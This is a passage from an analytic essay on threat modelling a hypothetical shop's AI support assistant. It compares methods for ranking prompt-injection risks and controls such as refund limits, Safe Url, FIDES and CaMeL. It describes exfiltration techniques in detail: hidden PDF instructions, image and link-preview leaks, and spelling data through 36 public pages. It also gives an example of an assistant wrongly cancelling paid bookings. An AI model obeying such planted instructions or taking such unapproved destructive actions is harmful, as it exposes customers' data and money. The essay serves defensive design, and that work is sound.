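The threat with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. The three threats lie on the line likelihood = 0.75 − harm/£10,000, so likelihood falls as harm rises. Every threat on this line that the grid rates low has an expected loss above £1,250, and every threat it rates medium has an expected loss of £1,250 or less. To decide which of a low-rated and a medium-rated threat on this line is worse, the shop would do better to toss a coin than to use the grid. Likelihood and harm don't always trade off so neatly, but an agent's common failures may well be milder than its rare ones.

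A better design helps somewhat. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, describes a grid whose cells grow as the risk increases. In a study, members of the public using this grid answered 11 of 18 questions correctly.

Unreliable ratings strengthen Shostack's case for delaying ranking, because the shop can revise a written list. But a longer list also needs more ratings, which are subject to the same errors.

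### The cost of searching first

The main reply to Shostack is that systematic searching takes time that most teams don't have. The student teams in the first two years spent an average of 25.1 combined hours on STRIDE, about half of it writing up what they found. They saved time by describing a threat once when it affected several similar parts. Without that shortcut, an average of 214 threats would have applied to each team's diagram. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one person might need up to 26 working days to analyse the largest diagram completely. That diagram had 26 parts, and the support assistant's diagram has 28. At the students' average of 1.8 correct threats an hour, the shop's analyst would find about 29 in her two days and have no time left to write them up.

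Software can do some of the searching. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) describe a scanner they built that reads an agent's code. For an agent with five tools, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats in about three seconds. But for what they call a moderately complex agent, it produced 204 recommended fixes, and someone still had to decide where to start. The scanner ranks fixes by how many threats each one addresses. At the shop, this could put a fix for twenty minor nuisances ahead of a cap on refunds.

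Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared searching before ranking with prioritising first. They gave two teams of car-industry experts six hours to analyse the design of a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. The team of three used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. The team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, first marking the most important assets on the diagram and then looking only for threats to those.

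| Result | Ranking last (STRIDE) | Ranking first (eSTRIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |

The STRIDE team's other 15 threats, such as "The phone can be hacked", were too vague to count as correct. The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats, and four more. It missed six of the STRIDE team's correct threats, none of them high priority. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so lack of time doesn't explain why it found fewer high-priority threats.

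Only one team used each method, so the difference may come from the people rather than the order of work. The eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, and some of the researchers had developed eSTRIDE. Still, the result is evidence against having to search everything to find the worst threats.

The eSTRIDE study is weaker evidence against Shostack's warning about threats that merely come to mind first, because the team spent its first day discussing what needed protection and writing down its assumptions, then followed the important assets through the diagram from end to end. The shop's analyst could do the same with customer records and the refund account. She would still have to mark the right assets and search carefully around each one.

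## The case for starting from the worst outcomes

An analyst can also begin with the harm and work back to the attacks that could cause it. Microsoft recommended this order in February 2026, advising teams to decide what they are protecting before they think about attacks. Its list of assets goes beyond databases and passwords to include users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, even though failures to protect them do the most lasting damage. It also advises teams to decide early which actions the system must never take, whatever the benefit. At the shop, one such rule might be that the assistant never sends one customer's details to someone else.

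### Why impact comes first

Risk managers traditionally multiply impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood makes the risk look smaller than it is and pressures teams to dismiss it as unlikely.

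Microsoft therefore uses impact to decide how urgently a risk needs attention, and likelihood to decide what kind of response suits it. Every risk needs a planned response, however unlikely it is. For rare but severe failures, a team may rely on staff to step in and review cases by hand. Frequent failures need automatic controls, since nobody could review them all. At the shop, an employee could approve the occasional email to an unfamiliar address, while software checked every reply for wrong return dates.

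Multiplying cost by likelihood misleads mostly because of how the likelihood is measured. Suppose a failure costs £5,000 and happens once in a million interactions. Its expected cost is half a penny per interaction, which looks negligible. At three billion interactions a day, the same failure happens 3,000 times a day and costs £15 million. A team could avoid dismissing such a failure by counting failures per day instead of per interaction.

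Scale is also a weak reason for a small business to put impact first. If the shop's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure will turn up about once every 500 days. A better reason is that the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed, since they can keep trying new wordings. Impact is easier to estimate because the shop knows how much money is in its refund account.

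### What to measure

Published measures of blast radius are still rough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) bases it on how sensitive the data is and how much the agent can do, and treats the ability to detect a problem and the cost of repairing it as separate considerations.

They also sort risks into low, medium and high impact, mainly by type. The warranty attack fits all three groups. It is low impact as a prompt injection and a misuse of a tool, medium because it exposes personal data, and high because it chains several tools together. To rate the attack, the shop has to look at what its own tools can reach.

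It can start with the accounts behind those tools. The order tool probably logs in to the shop's database with its own account. If that account can read every order, an attacker who steers the tool may be able to as well, even though the customer in the conversation should see only her own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take. The account's permissions also determine how many people an attack can affect, from one household to the shop's entire customer list.

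It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. There is little data on this, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If irreversible actions are that rare, an agent's owner could have a person approve every one of them, or about one call in 125. The shop should expect a higher share, because emailing customers is part of its assistant's job. Almost half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually reverse a change. Anthropic also judged each call in isolation, so an order lookup would count as harmless even if the next call emailed the result to a stranger. Privacy rules kept its researchers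 from checking the underlying data by hand, and they couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm). Calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and those that traded cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 2.2. Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions with one another, so a shop couldn't use them to decide, for example, that anything below 3 is acceptable.

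Time matters as well, because many attacks continue until somebody notices. A rough estimate is

total harm = harm per attack × attacks per day × days until detection

If an attacker obtains 40 £50 refunds a day, the shop loses £2,000 if someone checks the payments after one day and £14,000 if they check after a week. Microsoft recommends recording prompts, context and actions, because whether a team can contain an incident often depends on what it can see.

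Finally, an attack on one user may spread to others. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, points out that an agent may write a summary for one user on Tuesday and read it while helping another on Friday. He says memory gives blast radius "a time axis". A false returns address in the support assistant's memory could misdirect parcels from people who had no contact with the attacker.

### Two quick tests for dangerous combinations

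Before measuring anything, an analyst can check whether an agent meets the conditions for a serious attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent meets all three, an attacker can trick it into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Willison lists such attacks on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the means of sending data out.

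Ways for data to leave the system are easy to overlook. Willison counts among them any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, and links that a user might click. If the shop removed the support assistant's email tool, data could still leak through the web page tool.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

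- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam email telling the bot to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove the bot's exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only emails from trusted senders, or its access to sensitive data (B) by running it where there is none. To remove its ability to send messages freely (C), the developer can limit it to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once should not work unsupervised.

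An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. Hostile content it picked up online then can't make it send the internal data out.

The support assistant always has property A because the customer's message is untrusted. If it answered questions using only the public help pages, it would have no private data to leak, and the analyst could reasonably skip a path-by-path study. Once it can look up orders and send emails, it has all three properties and needs closer study. But most of the shop's customers ask about an order, so the rule would flag nearly every conversation without helping the analyst choose which tool to examine first.

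A design can also satisfy the rule and still be dangerous. Meta's original diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labelled every pair of properties "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule's mention of changing state, since his own trifecta covers only data theft. He later added a section objecting that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Meta has since changed the label.

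Willison's objection matters for the refund tool. Suppose the shop removes the order tool and concludes that the assistant no longer has property B. An attacker could still get the assistant to pay refunds, and the shop would catch this only if it remembered to count the payment account as a sensitive system. An attacker could also plant a false note in the assistant's memory even if the assistant had no access to a sensitive system.

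Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, uses the trifecta as a final check instead of a first filter. He traces realistic attacks through the system, draws attack trees for the highest-risk ones, and then checks every type of session for the trifecta's three elements. If a session has all three, he removes one, whatever the trees show. This protects against attack paths that nobody thought to draw, at least where the harm is data theft.

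### Working backwards with MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full method that starts from harm and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. In the hypothetical example, a developer runs a small online booking business alone and gives OpenClaw instructions through Telegram. The assistant also answers customers' emails and can query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices.

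The method has four stages:

1. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets. OpenClaw's setting has seven, including login credentials, the database and the business's customers.
2. The system's owner rates how much harm would follow if someone read, altered or disabled each asset. The ratings are Low, Moderate and High, and the analyst turns them into impact scenarios such as "customer records stolen".
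3. The analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario. The harm is at the root, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique into vectors, which are specific ways to carry it out in this system.
4. The analyst rates the likelihood of every vector and combines the ratings into a risk score.

An attack path's likelihood depends on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop them. For an accident, the analyst estimates how often the mistake would happen.

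An attacker needs only one vector for each objective and will choose the easiest, so an objective's rating is that of its likeliest vector. But he must achieve every objective, so the scenario's rating is that of its least likely objective:

scenario likelihood = minimum over objectives (maximum over vectors)

The risk score runs from 1 to 9. With Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, it equals likelihood times impact.

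### Stealing customer records

Van hamme and colleagues look most closely at a scenario in which a malicious customer emails the business an attachment with hidden instructions for the assistant to collect other customers' records and send them out. The attacker aims both to steer the model and to get the data out.

The developer wants the assistant to read customers' emails, so the rating for steering the model stays at High whatever the other controls. The scenario's likelihood is the lower of that rating and the rating for getting the data out, so it depends entirely on the second. Van hamme and colleagues discuss four routes for getting the data out, and the table shows each route's chance of getting past the controls.

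| Way out | No controls | Network sandbox | Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that sends data over the web | High | Low | Low |
| An email to the attacker | High | High | Low |
| An image in the Telegram reply | High | High | Low |
| A link in the Telegram reply | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Risk score** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The sandbox runs the assistant's commands without network access, which blocks the first route. It doesn't block the second, because the email tool runs outside the sandbox. It also doesn't block the third, in which the model puts customer data into an image's address and the Telegram app sends the data to the attacker's server by fetching the image automatically. A link works the same way, but someone has to click it. Two routes are still rated High, so the maximum is still High and the score stays at 3 × 3 =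 9.

An allow-list limits the addresses the assistant can email. Output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that contain hidden data before a reply reaches Telegram. Together with the sandbox, these controls reduce every route to Low. The scenario's likelihood becomes the minimum of High and Low, which is Low, so the score falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

By the same rule, leaving out any of the three controls returns the score to 9, because each blocks a route that the others leave at High. A developer who installed them one at a time would see no improvement in the score until the third. To show partial progress, Van hamme and colleagues also count the feasible vectors that remain. This count matters when deciding which paths to list one by one, because an analyst who followed only the easiest route would have blocked the command and left the email and the image open.

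The score of 3 may be too low. Van hamme and colleagues note that OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox and that ways out through it remain, but they don't mention the browser when discussing this scenario. An email allow-list and sanitised Telegram replies wouldn't stop the browser from opening a web address that contained customer data. Unless the developer also restricts the browser, the maximum rule would return the score to 9. The Low ratings also depend on output sanitisation working against an attacker who knows about it.

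### An accident in the same database

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings as well. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

This harm also requires two things. The model must write a wrong command, which Van hamme and colleagues rate Moderate, and the command must be able to change the data, which they rate High. The lower rating is Moderate, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6. If the developer gives the assistant an account that can only read the database, the second rating falls to Low and the score falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

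The read-only account would also stop the assistant from doing what the developer asked, because cancelling a booking changes the database. A read-only account suits an assistant that only answers questions. For an assistant that must make changes, Van hamme and colleagues suggest that a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent.

The accident also shows a gap in the Rule of Two. OpenClaw can make this mistake without untrusted input, so a version that read only the developer's instructions would satisfy the rule and could still cancel the wrong bookings. Meta says its rule is not sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes.

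A third scenario involves the same database but needs a different control. A competitor hides an instruction on a web page, and the assistant runs a query so large that the booking site stops working. The score is 9, and limits on the time and cost of queries reduce it to 3. A read-only account wouldn't help, because the query only reads data. An analyst who listed "the database" as a single sink could easily choose a control for one harm and leave the other two in place.

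### Does starting from impact shorten the list?

Van hamme and colleagues found nine impact scenarios for OpenClaw and rated eight of them High and one, a poisoned memory, Moderate. The eight rated High are stolen credentials, unauthorised messages, leaked source code, a disrupted booking service, stolen customer records, weakened security settings, corrupted records, and customers tricked by messages from the assistant.

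Nine scenarios are far fewer than the 101 questions that STRIDE produces for the support assistant, and each gives the analyst a specific place to start tracing. But if impact alone sets the priority, eight of the nine tie for first. OpenClaw has unusually broad powers, so a more limited assistant might produce a wider spread of ratings, but a three-point scale will still put many different harms in its top grade.

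MATRA separates the eight by likelihood, which it multiplies by impact, a method Microsoft rejects. A severe harm with a low likelihood scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a minor harm with a high likelihood. Microsoft's rule would put the severe harm first. A team that wants to follow both could use MATRA's trees to find the controls, then order the work by impact.

It could then break ties between severe harms by asking more detailed questions about blast radius. The developer can replace a stolen password but can't take back customers' addresses once a stranger has them. A disrupted booking site is obvious within minutes, but the developer may not discover weakened security settings for months. So stolen records and weakened settings deserve attention before a disrupted site, even though all three have the same rating.

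The scores also depend on expert judgement. If another analyst rated the chance of a wrong database command High instead of Moderate, the score for the accident would rise from 6 to 9. The impact ratings are just as uncertain, since the owner's table gives accidental corruption of the database a Moderate impact, but the scenario uses the High rating for deliberate attacks. With the Moderate rating, the read-only account would reduce the score from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

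Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse scales because the ratings are subjective, and they record a rating for every node so that others can challenge it. They suggest that results from test attacks could make the ratings more accurate. They acknowledge that an analyst can only draw attacks she knows or finds in a catalogue, and that their rule may understate the risk when several moderate paths interact. Shostack's warning about threats a team never considers also applies to harms, because the team won't draw a tree for a harm that isn't on its list.

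### Ranking the support assistant's sinks

The shop's analyst can rank her seven sinks by the worst that could happen through each. Suppose the refund account holds £40,000 and refunds have no limit. The order tool shows only the current customer's orders, the email tool can write to anyone, and all conversations share one memory. The rankings below are judgements about this invented shop.

| Sink | Worst outcome | Can the shop undo it? | Rank | Rank with refund limits |
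|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | The shop loses £40,000 | Perhaps in part | 1 | 4 |
| Send email | A stranger gets a customer's details, or other people get fraudulent emails from the shop's real address | No | 2 | 1 |
| Write to memory | Many customers send parcels to a false address | It can delete the note, but the parcels may be gone | 3 | 2 |
| Open web page | A stranger gets a customer's details | No | 4 | 3 |
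| Displayed reply | A customer follows bad advice | Sometimes | 5 | 5 |
| Look up order | Private details enter the conversation | Yes, if they go no further | 6 | 6 |
| Read help page | Almost nothing | Yes | 7 | 7 |

Email ranks above the web page because an attacker can use it both to leak data and to impersonate the shop. Memory and the web page are harder to rank against each other, because a leak through a web address may go unnoticed for longer, but a false note in memory can harm more people.

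Now suppose ordinary code outside the model caps refunds at £50 per customer. This cap protects the shop only if an attacker can't open many accounts, since 800 accounts at £50 each would still take the full £40,000. So the shop also limits total refunds to £1,000 a day, and someone checks the payments every evening. An attacker could then take about £1,000 before anyone noticed, and the refund tool drops from first place to fourth.

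The limits lower the impact of prompt injection from High to Low on MATRA's scale but leave its likelihood at High, so the score falls from 3 × 3 = 9 to 3 × 1 = 3. The controls in the OpenClaw example achieved the same reduction by making the harm less likely. Limits on impact are easier to rely on here because they work no matter how the attacker words the instructions.

The ranking would change again if the order tool could read every customer's orders. An attacker might then send the whole customer list out by email or through web addresses, and both sinks would move above even unlimited refunds. The ranking also depends on whose losses the analyst counts, and an analyst who counted only the shop's own losses would rank email too low.

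Each sink has three sources, so itemising the top four sinks gives the analyst 12 pairs, with 80 minutes for each over her two days. Once the refund limits are in place, she can test those limits directly and itemise only the other nine pairs, which leaves up to 107 minutes for each. For example, she can test whether two refund requests sent at the same moment can both get through before the code updates the day's total.

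## The case for covering the remaining paths with one control

Of the analyst's 21 pairs, the 12 she has listed for separate study end in a refund, an email, a note in memory or a request for a web page. The other nine end in the displayed reply, the order tool or the help-page tool, and they represent many paths. With up to eight tool calls, 6,046,617 sequences end in the displayed reply, including three in which the model answers without calling any tool.

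The main argument for not tracing these paths one by one comes from NVIDIA's 2025 framework. NVIDIA's staff concluded from their early work on agents that the risk comes mostly from the tools. They argue that if an agent has no tool that can take a sensitive or physical action, the primary risk of manipulating the model is misinformation, however complex the workflow. An action is potentially sensitive if it needs the user's authority, like a purchase or an email, or if it changes something physical, like a thermostat setting. By this reasoning, a path through eight tools that ends in text can do the same kind of harm as a path that uses no tools, so one safeguard can cover both.

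NVIDIA considers an agent without sensitive tools relatively low-risk only if its output is properly validated before use. It also lists displaying Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text and adding images, as a way to steal data. If a chat window loads images automatically, as Telegram does in the OpenClaw example, displaying a reply can do the same damage as using the web page tool.

The premise also concerns whole systems, and the support assistant has sensitive tools, so the premise applies to some of the assistant's paths only if those paths end in text. A path that looks up an order and then emails it to someone belongs with the email tool, even though the lookup changes nothing. NVIDIA is also reporting its experience, without data that would let others check it.

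### A point that every path crosses

One control covers a group of paths if every path in the group passes through the point where the control is applied. Each of the six million sequences in the support assistant's diagram ends with one of nine arrows into the displayed reply, three from the sources and six from the tools. If the shop checks each reply just before it reaches the customer's screen, the check applies to every sequence, and the analyst doesn't need to know what any of them looks like.

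In graph theory, a cut is a set of points that separates a start from a goal, and a minimum cut is the smallest or cheapest such set. An analyst who wants to stop a customer's order details from reaching a stranger could make the cut in several places.

| Where the controls sit | Points to guard | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer message, attachment and web page | 3 | Software has to recognise hostile text in any wording |
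| The model | 1 | The attacker may already control it |
| The order tool | 1 | Closing it would end most of the assistant's usefulness |
| Email, web page, memory and displayed reply | 4 | Each needs its own rule |

Memory is on the list because all conversations share it, so a stranger could ask the assistant about a note on someone else. The two smallest cuts are the least useful. Guarding four exits takes more work, but ordinary code can do it, and the assistant can still answer questions about orders.

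In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also warned that mistakes in design and programming leave paths around the intended limits, even in systems built with security in mind. A diagram won't show those paths, because it records what the designers meant to build.

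ChatGPT had a gap of this kind. OpenAI introduced a check on web addresses in December 2023, but the macOS and iOS apps lacked it, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog. The check was in a sensible place, but it didn't protect people using those apps.

### Five conditions for a class-level control

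The graph shows where a control has to sit, but not whether the control will work there. The five conditions below are a synthesis of the graph argument, complete mediation and failures that security researchers have reported since 2023. They are not an established checklist. One control can replace separate study of a group of paths if:

1. no path in the group goes around the control;
2. the worst outcome it still allows is known and tolerable;
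3. all the paths share a property that the control can check;
4. the control works even when an attacker has taken over the model;
5. someone repeats the test whenever the system gains a new ability.

The analyst can bound the worst outcome by looking at what is in the model's context. If the support assistant never looks up an order or reads from memory during a conversation, an attacker can steal only what the customer has typed or attached.

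Software must be able to test the shared property in the same way on every path. For example, it can check whether the recipient's address is on the customer's account. Whether the email is honest would be an unsuitable property, because software would have to interpret each email and check it against the facts behind it.

The control must also work without relying on the model's behaviour, which rules out the simplest safeguard, an instruction in the prompt. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers tried to extract a secret from a model instructed to protect it. Plain attacks never worked, but attacks worded to look like part of the task worked in 31.9 per cent of trials. Without that instruction, plain attacks still never worked and the reworded ones worked in 38.1 per cent, an increase small enough to be chance. The shop therefore shouldn't count "never reveal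 customer details" in the assistant's instructions as a control.

The same research found that a model leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials through OpenAI's programming interface but in none of 48 valid trials in ChatGPT. Safeguards around the model may explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT and don't claim to know the cause.

*Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies the same principle to stopping an agent during an attack. Containment has to work at the infrastructure layer, for example by revoking the agent's credentials, and should not depend on the agent cooperating.

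A system can gain an ability without anyone changing the agent. Apps such as Telegram and Slack show previews of links, and PromptArmor, a security company, notes that fetching a preview makes the same request as a click. If the model puts a customer's address in a link, the app sends it to the linked site as soon as the reply arrives. A shop that moved its assistant from its own website to Telegram would therefore have to test its controls again. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw on Telegram is exposed in this way by default. If so, MATRA's analysis of OpenClaw rated a leak through a Telegram link too low, at Moderate.

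### Judging content or removing an ability

An output filter estimates whether each reply is harmful. Nobody has an exact definition of harmful text, so the filter will make mistakes, and an adaptive attacker can look for wordings that it misses. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with input filters. It argues that recognising a well-made injection amounts to recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

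A filter on the reply also misses leaks that take another route. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), researchers at eBay, put hostile instructions in the titles and descriptions that an agent receives when it previews a web page. The instructions made the agent send private data out in its own web requests, while the reply on the user's screen could look harmless. The attack succeeded with a probability of about 0.89 in 480 runs. The agent used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, so the rate is weak evidence about leading models. But the route exists whatever the model, and improving a reply filter would not close it.

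The alternative is to remove the ability that the attack needs. If the chat window never loads images from outside the shop's website, no wording of the attacker's request will make it load one. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping its page-fetching tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This fix didn't require the model or a filter to recognise the attack.

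OpenAI has gone further with an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. Willison reports that it limits outgoing requests to prevent the last stage of a data theft. According to Anti-Abuse, a website on online abuse, it restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off images in replies and disables file downloads. It also switches off agent mode, so people who want an agent can't use Lockdown Mode. The setting doesn't stop prompt injection, and an attacker could still make the model give a false answer.

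Removing an ability works only if it removes every form of that ability. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails without approval only to the user's own inbox, but Willison reports that the inbox displayed those emails in a way that could leak data to an attacker through images. The support assistant would have the same problem if the shop let it email customers freely at their own addresses and allowed images in those emails.

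### How Safe Url checks a web address

Blocking every outside address would leave many agents with little to do. OpenAI's Safe Url instead tries to separate addresses that could carry private data from those that probably don't. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that users may not notice when an address carries their data out, because requests for images or previews can happen in the background.

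Attackers can get past a list of trusted websites because many respectable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. The security firm Tenable used such a link to get past an earlier version of OpenAI's check, which always allowed one well-known domain. OpenAI adds that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, which people would learn to click through.

Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the website's reputation:

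1. In advance, a program that has no access to users' conversations or accounts explores the public web and records the addresses it finds.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, Safe Url looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. Someone published the address independently of this conversation, so it is unlikely to contain this user's data.
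4. If the address isn't there, Safe Url tells the agent to try another website, or shows the user a warning and lets her decide.

The support assistant's request for a courier's public help page would go through, but a request with a customer's postcode added to the end of the page's address would be blocked, because the exploring program has never encountered that address.

Safe Url meets most of the five conditions. Software can check for an exact match, and the record doesn't depend on the model. Whether anything bypasses the check depends on OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI applies it to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool. Embrace The Red warns that some of the company's developers may not know about it and may build features without it.

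In the worst case, a patient attacker can still get some data out. Embrace The Red described the method in 2023 and says that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on Safe Url. The attacker publishes 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and waits for them to enter the record. The hidden instructions then tell the model to spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order, and each request passes because the page's address is public.

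The leak is slow, and its size is easy to estimate. If the attacker has N recorded pages and the agent opens n of them in an order the attacker can observe, the attacker learns about

n × log₂ N bits

With 36 pages, each request reveals one character, so a seven-character postcode takes seven requests. If the shop limited the assistant to three page requests per conversation, an attacker with 36 pages would get three characters. With 1,000 pages, he could distinguish a billion (1,000³) possibilities, enough for five characters but not for six, which need 2.2 billion. A limit on requests therefore reduces the leak without ending it. Embrace The Red also suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out the data but would still let some through.

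The same control can pass the test for one kind of data and fail it for another. Leaking a few characters may be tolerable for a home address but not for a four-digit PIN.

OpenAI claims only that Safe Url stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or hostile instructions, so the shop would need to treat it as a source.

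### How CaMeL and FIDES set rules for kinds of action

Safe Url guards one kind of exit, while two research systems, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply general rules to all of an agent's tool calls. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from a model that reads untrusted text. The untrusted text is stored in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. A "quarantined" model with no tools can read the text and answer questions about it.

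CaMeL and FIDES differ in what the planning model may learn. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan can't depend on results the agent obtains along the way. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read it, but then restricts what the agent can do.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the model combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with two basic rules:

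- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Kolluri and colleagues always allow calls that have no consequences. For tools that send data, they accept a call that satisfies either rule.

In the warranty attack, the rules would work like this:

1. The text of the customer's PDF arrives with an untrusted label, so FIDES puts it in a variable.
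2. The planning model has the quarantined model read the form and answer yes or no to the question of whether it covers kettles. The hidden paragraph can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain the address of a fake registry.
3. Suppose the planning model opens the whole PDF instead and obeys the hidden paragraph. Its decisions now count as untrusted, so the email breaks the rule on consequential actions.
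4. The code then checks who may read the data. The order record is for the customer and the shop, and the PDF is for the customer, the shop and the warranty site. An email that draws on both may go only to the people on both lists, the customer and the shop.
5. The registry is on neither list, so the code blocks the email or asks a person to approve it.

The rules would allow an email sending the same details to the customer herself, even if the hidden paragraph had prompted it. They apply regardless of how the attack reached the email tool or what wording it used, so the analyst doesn't have to list the paths. In their tests, Costa and colleagues covered 27 tools with three policies built from the two rules.

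The researchers ran FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks were planted in it. A shop has no such guide, and if it wrongly labelled its product reviews as trusted, an instruction hidden in a review would pass every check.

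The rules also block some legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent has to read data before it can decide what to do next.

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with rules | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
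| Banking | 96.2% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 87.6% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

The losses are largest where agents most often have to act on what they read. Many of the banking tasks, for example, involve opening a file and following the instructions in it, and FIDES can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one. A model newer than o1 would probably use the variables better, but the rules would still forbid the same actions.

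Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison is unfair to FIDES. They point out that existing products don't let agents act freely, and that GitHub Copilot Chat asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read. In their tests with the model o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. Fewer requests should also mean people pay more attention to each one.

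The paper also describes an agent that can ask a person to vouch for a whole document, so that one approval replaces ten. This would be risky at the shop, because the customer with the broken kettle believes the warranty form is genuine. She would vouch for it, and the hidden paragraph would become trusted text.

FIDES and CaMeL also assume the user is honest. This suits a personal assistant, where the danger comes from other people's emails and web pages. But the support assistant's user is a customer who may be lying to get a refund. The rules would allow the refund if the shop labelled her message as trusted, and labelling it as untrusted would block every refund a customer asked for. FIDES could protect the shop's customers from third parties, but the shop would still need the limits on refunds to protect itself from its customers.

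### Testing the three remaining sinks

Two of the support assistant's tools, the order tool and the help-page tool, only read the shop's own data. The web page tool also sends data to outsiders through its requests. When Kolluri and colleagues tested a browsing agent, they treated going to an address as consequential and scrolling as harmless.

The table applies the five conditions to the sinks that the analyst hasn't listed individually. The displayed reply has two rows because a control against leaks doesn't prevent misleading advice.

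| Sink | Proposed control | Result | Change that calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read help page | Code accepts only the number of a published article | Passes | The shop adds articles meant for staff |
| Look up order | Code returns only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Passes if every exit has its own control | Customers can use the assistant without logging in |
| Displayed reply: leaks | The chat window shows plain text, with no outside images or links | Passes | Replies also appear in another app |
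| Displayed reply: misleading advice | A filter checks each reply | Fails | |

The help-page tool passes easily because the worst an attacker can do with it is make the model read the wrong public article. If the tool accepted free text instead of an article number, and an outside company ran the search, the model could put a customer's address in the search terms, so the tool would belong with the exits.

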